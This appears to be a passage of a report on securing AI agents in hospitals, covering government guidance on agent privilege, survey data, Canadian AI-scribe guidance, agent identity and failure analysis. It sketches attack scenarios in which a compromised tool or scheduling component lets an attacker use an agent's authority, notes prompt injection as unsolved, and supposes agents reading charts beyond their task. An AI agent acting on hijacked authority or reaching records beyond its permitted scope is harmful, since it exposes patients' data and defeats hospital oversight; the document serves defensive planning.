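The agencies' first concern is excess privilege. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems and reviews that access only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record actions by a trusted agent. In a hospital, the low-risk tool might be a converter that turns scanned letters into text for the prior-authorisation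 agent. If the converter ran with the agent's credentials, an assessor would have to count 300,000 charts as accessible to anyone who controlled the converter.

In a second scenario, a poorly configured customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on the results. After an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent can still use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation has not separated them properly.

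Suppose a scribe's permissions are checked at 8 a.m., the hospital withdraws them at 10 a.m. because of a fault, and the scribe does not restart until 6 p.m. At ten charts a second, it could read another 288,000 charts after the hospital thought it had stopped.

To prevent this, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking identity and permission for every request at a central decision point. This makes an agent faster to stop, but the decision point could become a source of common-cause failure, like the reminder agent's gateway. The same guidance recommends overlapping controls so that protection doesn't depend on a single mechanism. A hospital can follow both recommendations by keeping a separate cap in the EHR that still works when the decision point fails.

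### Should hospitals use agents at all?

The agencies also write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." Patients' records are sensitive on any ordinary reading, so this advice rules out all three kinds of agent assessed here.

Many health organisations are doing otherwise. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for Imprivata. It found that 28 percent of organisations had agents in production and another 44 percent were piloting or testing new uses. Some of these agents may do work the agencies would accept, such as ordering supplies, but 88 percent of respondents expected agents to do clinical and administrative work with at least some autonomy.

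Seventy-two percent of respondents said "AI tools or agents are being deployed without formal IT approval." Bettelheim quotes that result but not the survey question. "AI tools or agents" could include a chatbot on a physician's phone, and a hospital with one unapproved tool counts the same as a hospital with a hundred, so the figure is not the share of agents that lack approval. Imprivata, which sells products that control who can log in to hospital systems, benefits if hospitals find the result alarming. The survey is reasonable evidence that unapproved use is common, but weak evidence of how many agents are involved or what they can reach.

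#### The case for following the advice strictly

A hospital can't take back a diagnosis that an agent has sent to a stranger, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent prompt injection. The agencies add that the relevant standards and tests of agents are still immature. Until they mature, the agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. The reminder agent is a good candidate for replacement, because an ordinary program could put a name, date and time into a fixed message, with no language model to mislead. If an insurer approves every request for a certain scan, dropping the request would save more work than automating it.

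Bettelheim writes that rural hospitals and clinics with tight budgets and overworked staff may need AI most but could be especially vulnerable. They are also less likely to have someone on call at night who can shut off an agent's access.

#### The case for clinical use under tighter limits

Refusing agents also has drawbacks for patients. A late authorisation request can harm someone waiting for a scan, and a physician who spends the evening writing notes has less time for messages. A ban may also lead staff to use tools that the hospital has not approved, leaving it with no patient filter, log or contract, as in the Ontario meeting.

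The advice also sorts tasks by sensitivity, which can be a poor guide to what an agent could reach, as the theft of Drift's tokens showed. A copy-and-paste scribe handles intimate conversations but can't open any charts. The advice itself includes human approval and short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if every organisation limited its agents to trivial work.

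A hospital could apply the two positions like this:

| Agent | Following the advice strictly | Clinical use under tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | None; the clinician writes or dictates the note | Copy and paste, with no EHR credential |
| Prior authorisation | The agent searches stored copies of insurers' public rules | One-patient tokens, a nurse's approval and a cap that the EHR enforces |
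| Patient messages | The agent answers questions about parking and opening hours | Drafts based on one patient's chart, sent only after a clinician's approval |

The middle column is the better starting point for a hospital that has not tested its boundaries or timed its response. A hospital that has done both can justify the right-hand column for particular agents if the measured reach stays below its ceiling. The case for the right-hand column is weakest for agents that send patients clinical messages without review, because neither a clinician nor a later correction can reliably prevent the harm. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical and growth officer, suggests credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. These would help with either approach, although his company has a commercial interest in such controls.

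### What two Canadian commissioners say about scribes

On 28 January 2026 the privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia each published guidance on AI scribes, three months after Ontario's commissioner wrote to the hospital about the 2024 recording. Neither document is binding, according to *The Rise of AI Scribes* by the law firm Aird & Berlis. Both commissioners accept that clinics may use scribes with patients, a more permissive position than the security agencies'.

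British Columbia's guidance is for private clinics and practices, because a different law covers the province's public hospitals. It focuses on choosing a supplier. A clinic should find out what data the supplier collects, whether the supplier trains models on that data, who else receives it, and how long the supplier keeps recordings. The clinic should also ask what happens to the data if the supplier goes bankrupt or merges.

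Ontario screens AI scribe suppliers centrally and had approved 18 by early 2026, so its privacy commissioner's guidance focuses more on what clinics themselves do. The commissioner says clinics should complete a privacy impact assessment before introducing a scribe, obtain patients' express consent, and check each note before it enters the record. They should also watch for later changes the supplier makes to the product.

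In both provinces, the clinic remains responsible even if an outside company runs the scribe. The advice on retention is the most useful for limiting reach. If 500 physicians each record 20 visits a day, a thief could find 300,000 recordings if the supplier keeps them for 30 working days, but only 10,000 if it deletes them daily. Aird & Berlis add that voice recordings are almost impossible to de-identify, so removing patients' names would not make the older recordings safe to keep.

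### How to tell which agent acted

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes many of the technical standards that US organisations follow. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify software and AI agents and control what they are authorised to do. The paper proposes a project and invites comments, so a hospital can't comply with it as it would with a standard. The six agencies' guidance, published three months later, refers readers to NIST's general frameworks for AI risk and network security.

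On identity, the agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys. They also recommend that the organisation keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents running, and refuse access to any that are not on it. These measures would establish whether the agent or a colleague withdrew an insurance request, but they would not reduce the damage if an approved agent lost its patient filter.

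### Who asks what happens when a control fails?

None of these documents asks, in so many words, what an agent could read, change or send if a named control stopped working. Several ask about failure in other ways:

| Document | Status | What it asks about failure |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | How to recover data and continue critical work after damage to a system |
| January 2025 proposal | Pending | The same in more detail, including a 72-hour target for restoring certain systems |
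| Six agencies' guidance | Voluntary | How to limit the blast radius when an agent misbehaves or fails |
| British Columbia's scribe guidance, as Aird & Berlis summarise it | Voluntary | Whether the supplier must report a breach |
| Ontario's scribe guidance, as Aird & Berlis summarise it | Voluntary | How to manage AI risks, with no specific question about a failed control |

The six agencies come closest. They warn that one failed component may compromise a whole system, and they recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis. In this technique, analysts list the actions that keep a system safe and ask what happens if each one is missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. For the reminder agent, one such action is refusing a request for a chart outside the next day's appointments. Analysts who ask what happens if that refusal is missing would see that the agent could reach the 50,000 charts.

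A US company can include what an agent could reach if a boundary failed in the risk analysis that HIPAA already requires. Its lawyers may reasonably worry that a table of worst cases would look bad in a lawsuit, especially if the company identified a serious weakness and ignored it. But if the company left out the table, the weakness would remain, and after a breach the company would have to explain why its analysis had missed it. It will be easier for the company to defend its analysis if it records a repair, an owner and a deadline beside each serious result.
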